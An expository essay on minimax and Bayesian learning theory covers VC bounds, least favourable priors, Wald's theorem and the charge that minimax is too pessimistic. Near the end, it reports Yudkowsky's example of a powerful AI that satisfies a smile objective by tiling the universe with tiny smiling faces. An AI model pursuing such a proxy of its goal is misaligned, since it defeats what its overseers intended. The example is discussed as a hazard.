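Wu and colleagues prove the lemma by removing one point. The number of labellings of n points is the number of labellings of the other n − 1, plus the number of those that the class can extend with either label at the removed point. The labellings that extend both ways have VC dimension at most D − 1. Otherwise they would label some D points in every way, and the class could label those points and the removed one in every way. Bounding both counts by induction and adding the bounds gives the formula.

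The chain of bounds is then

I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ) ≤ I(W; Yⁿ | Xⁿ)/n ≤ (D/n) log(en/D).

Multiplying by 3 gives an excess risk of order D log n/n. With D = 10 and n = 10,000, the excess risk is about 0.024. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues count the labellings slightly more loosely, as enᴰ, which would give 0.028.

Earlier information-theoretic bounds measured how much information a learned predictor contains about its training data. For threshold rules on the numbers from 1 to k, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues cite a proof that such a bound must grow with k for any learner that always fits its data, although a larger k does not make thresholds essentially harder to learn. Counting only the information in the labels avoids this problem, because a yes-or-no label carries at most log 2 nats, however many possible inputs there are.

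### A direct method without the logarithm

The one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has a better guarantee and uses no priors. It lists every way the class can label the n training inputs and the new input. It draws an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one of these n + 1 points, and gives each edge a direction.

The n known labels leave either one possible labelling or two. If there are two, they differ only at the new input, so a directed edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts the new input's label from the labelling the edge points to. It errs only if the edge points away from the true labelling.

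For a class of VC dimension D, one can direct the edges so that at most D arrows leave any labelling. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches how this bounds the error. Each arrow that leaves the true labelling corresponds to an error for a different choice of the new point. The n + 1 points come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the expected error is at most D/(n + 1).

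With threshold rules, for example, the learner can always predict "yes" when the new input lies between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes". It then errs only if the new input is the largest of all the "no" inputs, which has probability at most 1/(n + 1).

The table compares the bounds for D = 10 and n = 10,000 in the realizable case.

| Method | Bound on the minimax excess risk |
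|---|---|
| Random labels on rare points | at least 0.00017 |
| One-inclusion graph | at most 0.0010 |
| Mutual information, constant 0.72 | at most 0.0057 |
| Mutual information, constant 3 | at most 0.024 |

The true value lies between the first two rows. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that the constant in D/(n + 1) is the best possible for large n. So for some classes the second row is close to the true value and the first is about six times too low. The one-inclusion bound also holds for every input distribution, while the mutual-information argument works only for classes where the order of play can be swapped.

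The guarantee holds on average over training samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that for many classes, some ways of directing the edges produce an algorithm that does very badly on a small share of samples. A learner who needs low error on nearly every sample would have to choose the directions carefully or use another method.

The algorithm does well on average partly because its predictions need not come from a single classifier in the class. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) contrasts the algorithm with learners that choose whichever classifier in the class best fits the data. The standard bound for those learners contains a logarithm, as the mutual-information bound does.

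### The conjecture about the logarithm

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conjecture that their method can also remove the logarithm, because I should be of order D/n. The information in the next label is the total for n + 1 labels minus the total for n. If the totals were cD log(n + 1) and cD log n, with the same constant c, the difference would be about cD/n. They acknowledge that proving this requires analysing the two totals together, because separate upper bounds on them barely constrain their difference.

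The conjecture is false if it has to hold for every prior, as a minimax bound requires. Suppose there are n equally likely inputs, and exactly one of them, chosen uniformly at random, has the label "yes". The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule labels two inputs "yes".

After n examples, the "yes" input is still unseen with probability about 1/e. If it is unseen, about n/e inputs could still be the one. Averaging the learner's entropy over the possible samples and new inputs gives

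I ≈ (log n)/(en).

For n = 10,000, this is about 0.00034 nats, compared with a D/n of 0.0001, and their ratio grows without limit as n increases. A learner that always predicts "no" errs with probability only 1/n. The information is larger because a "yes", though rare, singles out one input from thousands.

The example uses a different class for each n, but a single compact class also works. For each n, √n rare inputs have probability 1/n each, and one common input, labeled "no", has the remaining probability. As before, one of the rare inputs is labeled "yes". As n grows, these distributions approach the one that always produces the common input, so the combined class is compact if it includes that limit. It still has VC dimension 1, and a uniform prior over the distributions for a given n makes I about (log n)/(2en).

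Any bound on I that covers all priors must therefore keep the logarithm, even though the one-inclusion graph removes it from the excess risk. Fogel and Feder (2025) find the same factor in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, where they fix the data in advance and test the learner on each example after training it on the others. They prove an upper bound of about D log n/n for every class of VC dimension D and show that some classes reach it.

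Xu and Raginsky obtain a rate of D/n from mutual information, but they hold the prior fixed while n grows. The total entropy of n labels is at most D log n + 1. If the entropy of the next label is asymptotically c/n, the total grows as c log n, so c cannot exceed D. Their proof assumes that the relevant limits exist.

This does not contradict the example, where the prior changes with n. If the number of possible inputs stayed fixed at 10,000, a learner with a million examples would almost certainly have found the "yes" input. But the sample size at which the D/n rate begins to hold can depend on the prior, and a minimax bound must hold for every prior at the same n.

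### Existence without an algorithm

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe their upper bounds as "not constructive". For each prior, the learner should follow the Bayes rule. The minimax theorem then shows that some learner does nearly as well on every distribution, without identifying that learner. For a finite class, for instance, the geometric proof is by contradiction. If no learner had this guarantee, a separating surface would give a prior that violates the Bayesian bound.

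One could look for a minimax learner by first finding a least favourable prior, but that prior may be very hard to find. It may also have several tied Bayes rules, not all of them minimax, as in the two-coin game without data.

Log loss removes the problem of ties, because two different forecasts cannot both be optimal for an outcome the learner might face. By Haussler and Opper's theorem, Bayes forecasts can also come arbitrarily close to the minimax value. The prior is still hard to find. *Misspecified Universal Learning* notes there is usually no formula for it, and Fogel and Feder say none is known for predicting the next roll of a die with unknown probabilities after a training sample. Vituri and Feder (2024), in *Universal Batch Learning Under The Misspecification Setting*, approximate the prior numerically by extending the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm, a standard way to compute channel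 capacity.

For other losses, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give an explicit algorithm only when the world's prior comes from a limited set. Minimax learners for larger classes often come from arguments that do not use priors. Kotłowski's *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting* considers a learner who must choose one of K experts, each with its own unknown distribution of losses between 0 and 1. Kotłowski first looked for a least favourable prior but found the search "futile" because the set of possible distributions was too large.

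The minimax learner can be found by symmetry instead. The world can rearrange the experts in any order, so treating them differently because of their names doesn't help a learner in the worst case. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1, and consider the learner that follows the expert with the smallest total loss so far, breaking ties at random. It has the lowest excess risk on every distribution among learners that ignore names, so it is minimax. For losses between 0 and 1, it remains minimax if it first rounds each loss to 0 or 1 at random so that its expected value is unchanged.

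## Whether a least favourable prior can be a belief

When the duality gap is zero, a minimax algorithm is a Bayes rule for every least favourable prior. This is because its average excess risk under such a prior is at most its worst-case excess risk, which equals the lowest average that any algorithm can reach under that prior. Some people conclude that minimax is Bayesian reasoning with a particular prior, and that the two camps disagree only about which prior to use. They rely mainly on a theorem of Wald's that covers many more rules than the minimax ones.

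### Rules that no other rule dominates

One rule dominates another if its excess risk is never higher and is lower on at least one distribution. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

In the two-coin game with one flip, copying the flip has an excess risk of 0.12 on either coin. Guessing the opposite has 0.28, and ignoring the flip and guessing at random has 0.2, so copying dominates both. Suppose a learner instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy the flip or guess 1. This rule has an excess risk of 0.06 on the 0.7 coin and 0.26 on the 0.3 coin, and no rule dominates it. It is also a Bayes rule for the prior that gives the 0.7 coin probability 0.7. Under that prior, copying and always guessing 1 tie for the lowest average excess risk, so any mixture of them is optimal too.

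Wald's complete class theorem generalizes this example by showing that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. If there are finitely many distributions, the separating-surface argument for the finite minimax theorem also proves this result. The surface now separates the points representing all the rules from the points that would dominate the admissible rule.

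Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, also give the converse for the finite case, that a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every distribution a positive probability. If the prior gives some distribution zero probability, the Bayes rule may be inadmissible. Suppose the learner has either a two-headed coin or the 0.3 coin, and its prior puts all the probability on the two-headed one. Always guessing 1 is then a Bayes rule, but copying the flip dominates it. Neither rule has any excess risk on the two-headed coin, but on the 0.3 coin copying has an excess risk of 0.12, while always guessing 1 has 0.4.

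Wald needed compactness and continuity to handle infinitely many distributions. Duanmu and Roy prove a version for compact classes on which every rule's expected loss is continuous. In such a class, a rule is Bayes exactly when no other rule beats it everywhere by some fixed margin. A minimax rule meets this condition, since a rule that beat it everywhere by a fixed margin would have a smaller worst-case expected loss.

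The link is weaker without compactness. In the unbounded normal-mean problem, the average of the measurements is admissible even though it is only a limit of Bayes rules. It also results from applying Bayes' rule to an improper prior, one spread evenly over the whole line with an infinite total. But limits of Bayes rules need not be admissible. Charles Stein showed that when three or more normal means are estimated together, another rule dominates the averages.

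Later authors relaxed Wald's conditions. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how Le Cam removed the requirements that the loss be bounded and the set of decisions compact. Duanmu and Roy allow priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) continues this approach. Several of these extensions broaden what counts as a prior, and it is hard to see how an improper or infinitesimal prior could describe what someone believes.

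A LessWrong post, *the objective bayesian programme*, suggests that the theorem, read loosely, contains the whole philosophical justification of Bayesianism. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* objects that the theorem does not tell anyone which decision rule to use, whereas the minimax criterion does. In the two-coin game, always guessing 1 and copying the flip are both admissible, but the worst case of always guessing 1 is more than three times as bad. The objection seems right. The theorem gives a learner a reason to avoid dominated rules, but a learner can do that without believing the prior that corresponds to its rule.

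### Priors that depend on the plan

The least favourable prior for a coin's bias t depends on what the learner plans to do with the coin, whereas a belief about t should depend on what the learner knows about the coin. For n tosses and squared loss, one such prior is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which concentrates around ½ as n grows. It gives a 47% probability that t is between 0.4 and 0.6 if the learner plans 100 tosses, and 96% if they plan 10,000.

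Choosing a different least favourable prior does not help. The minimax forecast is unique, and it determines the first n + 1 moments of any prior for which it is the Bayes forecast. Every least favourable prior for n tosses therefore has the same variance, 1/(4(1 + √n)), so no prior is least favourable for two different sample sizes. Suppose a researcher with a Beta(5, 5) prior plans 100 tosses and then gets the money for 10,000. To stay minimax with a Beta prior, the researcher has to lower the probability that t exceeds 0.7 from about 10% to less than 0.002%, without learning anything about the coin.

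This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence data provide about an unknown quantity depends only on how probable the data are under each possible value of that quantity. Suppose the first 100 tosses produce 60 heads. The probability of that sequence is t⁶⁰(1 − t)⁴⁰, however many tosses the learner planned. But a learner using the prior for 100 tosses forecasts 0.591, while one using the prior for 10,000 forecasts 0.55.

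*The objective bayesian programme* calls this a blatant violation, and notes that the prior can also depend on the rule for when to stop collecting data. It adds that a procedure's performance guarantees hold under any stopping rule chosen in advance. The second learner's guarantee, for example, covers its forecast after 10,000 tosses but not one made after 100. Minimax evaluates a whole procedure before any data arrive, and the sample size is part of the procedure. The violation is therefore a problem for someone who treats the prior as a belief, but not for someone who only wants the guarantee.

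The least favourable prior also depends on the loss function. If the squared error is divided by t(1 − t), the uniform prior is least favourable for every sample size n. But a learner who treated the least favourable prior as a belief would still have to change its mind about the coin whenever the loss function changed.

The Bayes forecast depends on the prior and the weight on errors only through their product. The forecast (S + 5)/110 is optimal for a Beta(5, 5) prior with squared error, and also for a Beta(6, 6) prior with squared error divided by t(1 − t). Someone who sees a learner use this forecast cannot tell which of the two priors the learner holds, or whether it holds either.

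In medical trials, the least favourable prior can depend on the question asked, even when the treatment, the patients and the data are the same. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* considers both the average effect of a treatment on the patients in the trial and its average effect in a much larger population from which they were drawn. In a large trial with n patients, the least favourable prior for the first target gives the average effect a standard deviation of about 1.4/n^(1/3), and the prior for the second gives it about 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 patients, these are 0.06 and 0.10.

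For the first target, the hardest cases found by computer are also odd. They include trials where the treatment helps some patients and trials where it harms some, but none where it does both. Someone who held this as a belief would be certain that a treatment that harms anyone in the trial helps none of the other patients.

The minimax procedure assigns each patient to treatment by a fair coin flip and shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. The usual procedure treats exactly half the patients and compares the two groups' averages. With 100 patients, the usual procedure's worst-case squared error is about 40% higher, but both procedures are admissible. Since there are finitely many possible patterns of yes-or-no outcomes, both are Bayes, for different priors. The minimax procedure does best when the true effect is small, so a researcher who expects a large effect has a reason to prefer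 the usual one.

### Priors on a few points

The two-point prior for a normal mean in a short interval remains least favourable well beyond the width of 1.15 standard deviations mentioned earlier. Casella and Strawderman (1981) prove this in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean* for intervals up to about two standard deviations wide. For a standard deviation of 1 and an interval from −m to m, *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL* gives the limit as m ≈ 1.0567, a width of about 2.11.

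With m = 1, the Bayes estimate after a measurement y is tanh(y), which is 0.46 for y = 0.5 and 0.96 for y = 2. Its excess risk is 0.45 if the true mean is −1 or 1, and 0.39 if it is 0. The best linear estimate, y/2, has a worst-case excess risk of 0.5.

A person who believed this prior would be certain that the mean is not 0, even after a measurement of exactly 0. But the prior leaves out 0 only because the estimate does better there than at the ends.

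In wider intervals, that estimate would do worse in the middle than at the ends, so the least favourable prior also puts some probability inside the interval. Casella and Strawderman give conditions under which a three-point prior is least favourable. However wide the interval, the least favourable prior is unique and has finitely many points. The Bayes estimate's excess risk is a very smooth (analytic) function of the true mean, so unless it is constant, it can reach its maximum at only finitely many points. For the coin, this excess risk is constant, so a Beta prior can be least favourable.

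*Constrained Minimax Estimation of the Mean of the Normal Distribution* (Feldman, 1991) limits the average, under the prior, of an even power of the mean, such as its square, instead of limiting the mean to an interval. The least favourable prior is then either normal or concentrated on separate points.

Priors on a few points also arise when the learner chooses among treatments. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, studies a trial of J treatments, after which a decision-maker picks one treatment and loses the difference between the best treatment's average result and that of the one picked. The least favourable prior has exactly J points, one for each treatment that could be the best. With two treatments, the minimax rule is to pick the one with the better result in the trial. With three or more, if some results are noisier than others, the rule requires stronger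 evidence to pick a treatment with a noisy result.

### How a computer finds the prior

A computer can find a least favourable prior by repeatedly playing the game with the world moving first. In each round, the world announces a prior and the learner replies with a Bayes rule. The world then shifts probability towards the distributions on which that rule did badly.

In the two-coin example with no flips, the learner guesses 1 when the prior favours the 0.7 coin, so its excess risk is 0 on that coin and 0.4 on the other. The world moves probability to the 0.3 coin until the learner switches to guessing 0, and then moves it back. With small steps, the prior's average over many rounds approaches ½ for each coin. The learner's guesses alternate, so using the guess from a randomly chosen round comes close to the minimax rule, which is to guess at random.

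*Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) proves that a method of this kind works when the unknown parameters lie in a compact set and every rule's risk changes at a limited rate as the parameters vary. In each round, the world adds a random perturbation to the total risk of the learner's earlier rules at each parameter value, then looks for the value where the result is largest. Because the perturbation is random, this choice has a probability distribution. The learner takes that distribution as the prior and replies with its Bayes rule.

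After T rounds, the average of the priors is approximately least favourable, and a rule picked at random from those rounds is approximately minimax. If the loss is convex, the learner can average the rules' estimates instead. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the program can solve both players' problems accurately enough. The order of play matters even inside the program, because neither player could move if each waited to see the other's move.

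Earlier programs by Nelson and by Kempthorne searched for the prior's points directly, but only in problems with one unknown number. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* uses a simpler update for the problem with a mean between −m and m:

1. Place evenly spaced points from −m to m and give each a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get a prior, and find its Bayes estimate.
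3. For each point, simulate one measurement as if that point were the true mean, and record the squared error of the estimate.
4. Multiply each point's weight by exp(η × squared error), where η is a small fixed number, and go back to step 2.

The program returns the average of all the priors. One simulated measurement per point is enough in each round because the random errors tend to cancel over many rounds.

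For m = 1, the program uses 141 points and about 63,000 rounds, and takes around 3 seconds. For m = 3, it uses 1,301 points and 2.3 million rounds, and takes about 2 hours. For m from 1 to 4, the resulting estimate's worst-case excess risk is between 6% and almost 18% lower than the best linear estimate's. No estimate could improve on the linear one by more than 20%. When the program is limited to 15 minutes, the improvement at m = 3 falls from about 14% to almost 6%.

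One can check the estimate without knowing the true least favourable prior. Its average excess risk under the computed prior is a lower bound on the minimax value, and its worst-case excess risk is an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the estimate is nearly minimax.

This program uses the Bayes estimate for the average prior rather than a mixture of the estimates from all the rounds. That works for squared error, but in the guessing game with no flips it could give a rule that always makes the same guess, which has a worst case of 0.4.

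The paper applies its method to estimating how output or productivity responds to a shock such as a tax change. One standard technique is precise but possibly biased, and another is noisier but has little bias. The minimax combination of the two depends on m, which measures how large the bias could be. If errors in the model account for at most 1% of the unexplained variation, then m = √(0.01T), where T is the number of observations. With up to 111 observations, the least favourable prior puts the bias at one of its two extremes, and with more observations it also gives weight to values in between. In a study of how interest-rate shocks affect industrial production, with 269 months of data, m is about 1.64. In that study and three others, the combined estimate is very close to the noisier technique's.

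### Jeffreys' prior and reference priors

Under log loss, one prior can be nearly least favourable for all large samples. When the learner forecasts n outcomes in sequence, the least favourable prior is the one that maximises the information the data give about the true distribution. Barron and Clarke (1994), in *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk*, show that in smooth families, Jeffreys' prior comes close to this maximum as n grows.

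The density of Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter. For one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability t, the Fisher information is 1/(t(1 − t)), so the prior is Beta(½, ½). The information from n tosses is n times as large, but the constant factor cancels when the density is normalised, so the prior is the same for 100 tosses as for 10,000. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 60.5/101, or 0.599.

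*Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) compares the learner's total log loss with that of the best parameter in hindsight. For exponential families, a broad set of models, variants of Jeffreys' prior achieve the minimax value in the limit, provided the best-fitting parameter is not at the edge of its range.

For small samples, the exact least favourable prior still depends on n. With a single toss, it puts probability ½ on a two-headed coin and ½ on a two-tailed one, because the toss then reveals which coin it is.

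Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule. If the learner tosses until the 60th head instead of stopping after 100 tosses, the prior's density is proportional to 1/(t√(1 − t)). If the 60th head comes on the 100th toss, the forecast is 0.597, compared with 0.599 for 60 heads in a fixed 100 tosses. The difference is small, but it violates the likelihood principle.

Clarke and Ghosal's *High dimensional reference priors* credits José Bernardo with introducing this maximum-information prior to Bayesian statistics in 1979 as the "reference prior". Bernardo reasoned that such a prior lets the data have the greatest expected influence on the posterior. Ibragimov and Hasminskii had shown in 1973 that Jeffreys' prior has this property for large samples, if the statistician wants to estimate every unknown in the model.

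Defenders of reference priors usually treat them as conventions for reporting results, not as beliefs. *The objective bayesian programme* discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's argument that people have probabilities even for one-off events, such as car engines becoming obsolete by 1970, because they would bet on them. The post accepts this as a reason to use a personal prior when betting, but not when publishing a scientific paper, where other people need a justification for the prior. With a reference prior, two laboratories that run the same experiment and get the same data will report the same posterior. The prior can then reasonably depend on the experiment, because its purpose is to show what people can learn from that experiment.

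However, readers with other information cannot simply adopt the published posterior as their belief. The post mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that scientists should report only likelihood ratios, which readers can combine with their own priors. For example, 60 heads in 100 tosses favour a bias of 0.6 over a bias of 0.5 by about 7.5 to 1, whatever the prior or the planned number of tosses. The post objects that teachers could then no longer say that gravity accelerates objects at about 9.8 m/s², and would have to give students a likelihood for every possible value.

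## The charge that minimax is too pessimistic

A learner who uses a least favourable prior without believing it prepares for conditions it does not expect. Critics think this is too pessimistic. They argue that nothing chooses the data distribution in order to hurt the learner, that a rule built for the worst case gives up performance in other cases, and that people usually know enough about a problem to discount the worst case.

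Efron (1998), in *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century*, writes that "There couldn't be a more pessimistic and defensive theory than minimax". He is comparing the temperaments of Bayesians, who start from a prior, and frequentists, who judge a method by how it performs over repeated samples. He considers this difference more psychological than philosophical. He describes Bayesians as risk-takers and minimax as an extreme case of frequentist caution, which assumes that anything that can go wrong will. He also gives the minimax side a retort, that Bayesians think "If anything can go right it will". His own sympathies are with the statistician R. A. Fisher, who was cautious but did not worry much about pathological cases.

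Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues guess that Efron was objecting to a world that sees the algorithm before it chooses a distribution. The passage does not mention the order of play, and changing the order would not answer the charge of pessimism, because when the duality gap is zero, a world that moves first by choosing a prior can force the same excess risk as one that moves second.

### What caution costs for a coin

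In the coin example, the minimax forecast after 100 tosses with S heads is (S + 5)/110. Its excess risk is 0.00207 whatever the coin's bias t, while the excess risk of the plain share of heads, S/100, peaks at 0.0025 when t is ½. The minimax forecast therefore lowers the worst case by 17%, but it does worse than the plain share on 58% of the possible biases, and its average excess risk is 24% higher if all biases are equally likely.

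With 10,000 tosses, the trade-off is much worse. The minimax forecast lowers the worst-case excess risk by only 2%, while its excess risk is higher for 86% of the possible biases and 47% higher on average.

The minimax forecast does worst compared with the plain share when the event is rare. Suppose each toss is a card payment, heads means fraud, and 1 payment in 100 is fraudulent. After 100 payments, the minimax forecast averages 5.5%, and its excess risk is 21 times that of the plain share.

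The table compares four forecasts after 100 tosses. The last is the Bayes forecast for a Beta(50, 50) prior, which suits someone confident that the coin is nearly fair.

| Forecast | Excess risk at t = 0.5 | Excess risk at t = 0.01 | Average over all biases | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share, S/100 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| Uniform prior, (S + 1)/102 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
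| Minimax, (S + 5)/110 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| Beta(50, 50) prior, (S + 50)/200 | 0.0006 | 0.0600 | 0.0213 | 0.0625 |

The forecast from the uniform prior has a 21% lower average excess risk than the minimax forecast, but a 16% higher worst case. Most people would probably accept that trade unless they expected a nearly fair coin. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the minimax forecast is better, with an average excess risk 16% below that of the plain share.

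The minimax forecast does poorly on rare events partly because of the loss function. Squared error penalizes a forecast of 5.5% for a 1% risk the same as a forecast of 54.5% for a 50% risk. Under Hoff's weighted loss, which makes errors about rare events count for more, the plain share is minimax. Someone who dislikes the minimax forecast for fraud may therefore be using the wrong loss function.

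In some problems, guarding against the worst case barely hurts performance in other cases. When losses are 0 or 1, for example, no learner that ignores the experts' names can beat Kotłowski's minimax learner on any distribution.

### Guarantees without malice

Wald granted in his 1950 book that nature can hardly be said to want to maximize the statistician's risk, in a passage quoted in *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011). He defended minimax on the ground that the statistician does not know nature's choice, so it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature wanted this.

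Not knowing which coin one has is no reason to act as if it were the worst one. A better argument for minimax is that its guarantee holds for every coin, whether someone chose the coin to cause trouble or found it in the street. A learner can want that guarantee simply because the bias is unknown, without assuming the worst.

Some data sources respond to the learner. Suppose a bank finds that 90% of last year's card fraud involved purchases of more than $1,000, and starts to flag all such purchases. Thieves who work out the rule will keep each purchase under $1,000. Spammers adapt to filters in the same way. For these problems, it is realistic to assume an opponent who knows the algorithm.

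However, the standard minimax guarantee does not help the bank, because it covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training data. The bank needs a guarantee like those in online learning, where the world can choose a new outcome in every round.

A cautious method can also protect against other people's opinions. Efron, in *Modern Science and the Bayesian-Frequentist Controversy*, repeats a definition of a frequentist as a Bayesian who tries to do well, "or at least not too badly", against any possible prior. The aim is to reach conclusions that withstand an opponent's scrutiny. In Efron's example, the US drug regulator, the FDA, wants objective proof that a new drug works and does not care about the prior opinion of its maker, Pfizer. Pfizer may still use that opinion to plan its research. No adversary decides how well the drug works, but a company that could choose the prior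 would have an obvious interest in the choice.

### Knowledge that might be wrong

A minimax learner can use some kinds of knowledge by leaving distributions out of the class W. If the bank knows that at most one payment in ten is fraudulent, it can drop every t above 0.1. For the remaining values, the plain share has an excess risk of at most 0.0009, while the forecast designed for all coins has 0.00207, more than twice as much. A bank that still used that forecast would be too pessimistic only because it had chosen too large a class.

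Other knowledge cannot be expressed through the choice of W. For example, the learner may know that most coins are nearly fair and a few are not. To use this knowledge, the learner needs a prior, or at least a set of plausible priors.

The Beta(50, 50) row in the table shows how much a wrong prior can increase excess risk. Compared with the minimax forecast, this forecast has less than a third of the excess risk if the coin is fair, but 30 times as much if the coin has two heads.

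Anyone would notice 100 heads in a row, but smaller errors in the prior are harder to detect. If t is 0.4, a typical sample has 40 heads. A learner with the Beta(50, 50) prior expects a result at least that lopsided about one time in six, so it has little reason to doubt the prior. Yet its excess risk is 0.0031, 50% more than the minimax forecast's and also more than the plain share's.

We can work out what a prior implies for a coin, but in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the speaker who defends frequentism argues that this is much harder in larger problems. Suppose the unknown is a function from numbers to numbers. The Solomonoff prior, which favours functions that short computer programs can produce, is impossible to compute. A neural network with random weights also gives a prior over functions, but someone has to choose its width and depth.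 Making both infinite might avoid the choice, but the speaker says that infinite width turns the network into a random process with no internal features, and infinite depth stops its output from depending on its input. Any particular choice makes most functions so improbable that the learner will never arrive at them, whether or not anyone intended this.

The other speaker objects that some worlds are more likely than others, and that a learner should do better in the more likely ones. The frequentist replies that one can check how an algorithm does in those worlds without deriving it from a prior. In a joint statement at the end, the two agree that frequentism describes algorithms people can run, and that the strict use of Bayesianism is limited to cases where computation is unlimited. They also call for theories that guide the choice of algorithm. They leave open how important it is to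 have beliefs that no probability distribution can express.

This argument supports studying guarantees, but not minimax in particular. If we know an algorithm's excess risk on every distribution, we can still give more weight to the distributions we think likely, whereas the minimax criterion depends only on the largest excess risk.

### Steinhardt's defence and the replies

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt argues that frequentist methods don't need most of the assumptions Bayesians make. The main example is a gambler who sees how other people bet on each horse race before placing a bet. After enough races, the gambler can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of these bettors, however the races' results are related.

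If every loss is between 0 and 1, Orabona's bound for learning from experts is √(2T ln d), where T is the number of races and d is the number of other people. By this bound, about 460 races are enough for the gambler to come within 0.1 per race of the best of ten other people. With a billion other people, the number rises only to about 4,100.

Steinhardt compares what each side has to assume. The gambler assumes that at least one of the other people bets well, and is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that person. A Bayesian method is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other if the data came from the prior, but Steinhardt thinks this assumption very rarely holds. Since Bayesian methods often work anyway, they must depend on some other, unstated assumption.

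One reply is that problems in which an opponent can set every outcome are games, not statistical problems, because there is no distribution to estimate and no posterior to compute. Solving such a game without Bayes' rule does not make the solution frequentist, just as solving the wave equation without it does not. On this view, statistics deals with a world that may change, but not in response to the learner. For example, people may stop clicking on an advertisement because the product has gone out of fashion, whichever algorithm the advertiser uses.

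The gambler's guarantee holds whether or not we call the problem statistics. The bound applies to every sequence of results, so it covers changing fashions as well as hostile opponents. The reply is more convincing as a point about the better performance the gambler might give up. The guarantee is only as good as the best single person to copy, and an advertiser with a good model of how fashions change might do much better.

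Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments. He wrote that Bayesianism is a background theory that should explain why any successful method works, and that a good frequentist algorithm does not count against it. He also doubted that guarantees based on past performance would hold when circumstances change. In his example, an AI system has so far always produced smiles by making people happy, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces instead.

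Steinhardt answered with a sketch of an online learner that can ask its programmers what to do, at a small fixed penalty. It would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain and would gradually begin to act on its own. Steinhardt added that everyone has to make some assumptions, because without any, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. On this view, a Bayesian only gives the explosion a low prior probability, which does not solve the problem.

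Both approaches therefore have to discount some possibilities. The minimax learner leaves them out of W, so its guarantee does not cover them. The Bayesian gives them a small probability, which later evidence can raise as long as it is not zero. In this respect, the minimax learner can be less cautious than the Bayesian.

Steinhardt's earlier essay *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012) takes a milder position. It recommends Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when there is no good prior or the user needs a guarantee. One commenter compared this to the study of algorithms, where computer scientists use both worst-case and typical running time without arguing about which is correct. The worst case matters for systems with strict deadlines, and the typical case for most others.

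### Savage's ladder

How pessimistic minimax is also depends on whether it limits raw loss or excess risk. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) shows how badly minimax can work with raw loss, using the example of a person about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not.

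A person who minimizes the largest possible loss throws the ladder away, which limits the loss to 1. Now suppose a free test of the ladder wrongly passes one defective ladder in a million. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test has an expected loss of 1.000009, which is more than 1, so the minimax choice is still to throw the ladder away, whatever the test shows. Savage concludes that this version of minimax is "utterly untenable for statistics", because it can make even excellent data useless.

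Savage's remedy was to subtract the smallest loss available in each case, as excess risk does. Throwing away a defective ladder then has an excess loss of 0, but throwing away a sound one has an excess loss of 2, because the person loses 1 instead of gaining 1. Using a defective ladder has an excess loss of 9, because the person loses 10 instead of 1. If the test is wrong 5% of the time for either kind of ladder, following it has an expected excess loss of 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.10 when it is sound. Always throwing the ladder away has an excess loss of 2 when it is sound, so the person now does better to follow the test.

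According to Savage, Wald always stated the minimax rule in terms of raw loss, but the problems Wald considered typical had a best possible loss of zero in every state of the world. In such problems, the rule gives the same result for raw loss and excess loss. The same is true in realizable learning problems, where risk and excess risk are equal.

The same difference appears when a learner chooses between predictors. Suppose predictor f has a loss of 0.50 in world A and 0.05 in world B, while predictor g has a loss of 0.48 in A and 0.40 in B.

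| Predictor | Loss in A | Loss in B | Worst loss | Excess loss in A | Excess loss in B | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| g | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A learner who minimizes the worst loss picks g. In world A, where both predictors do badly, g's loss is 0.02 lower than f's, but in world B, where f is very good, g's loss is 0.35 higher. A learner who minimizes the worst excess loss picks f.

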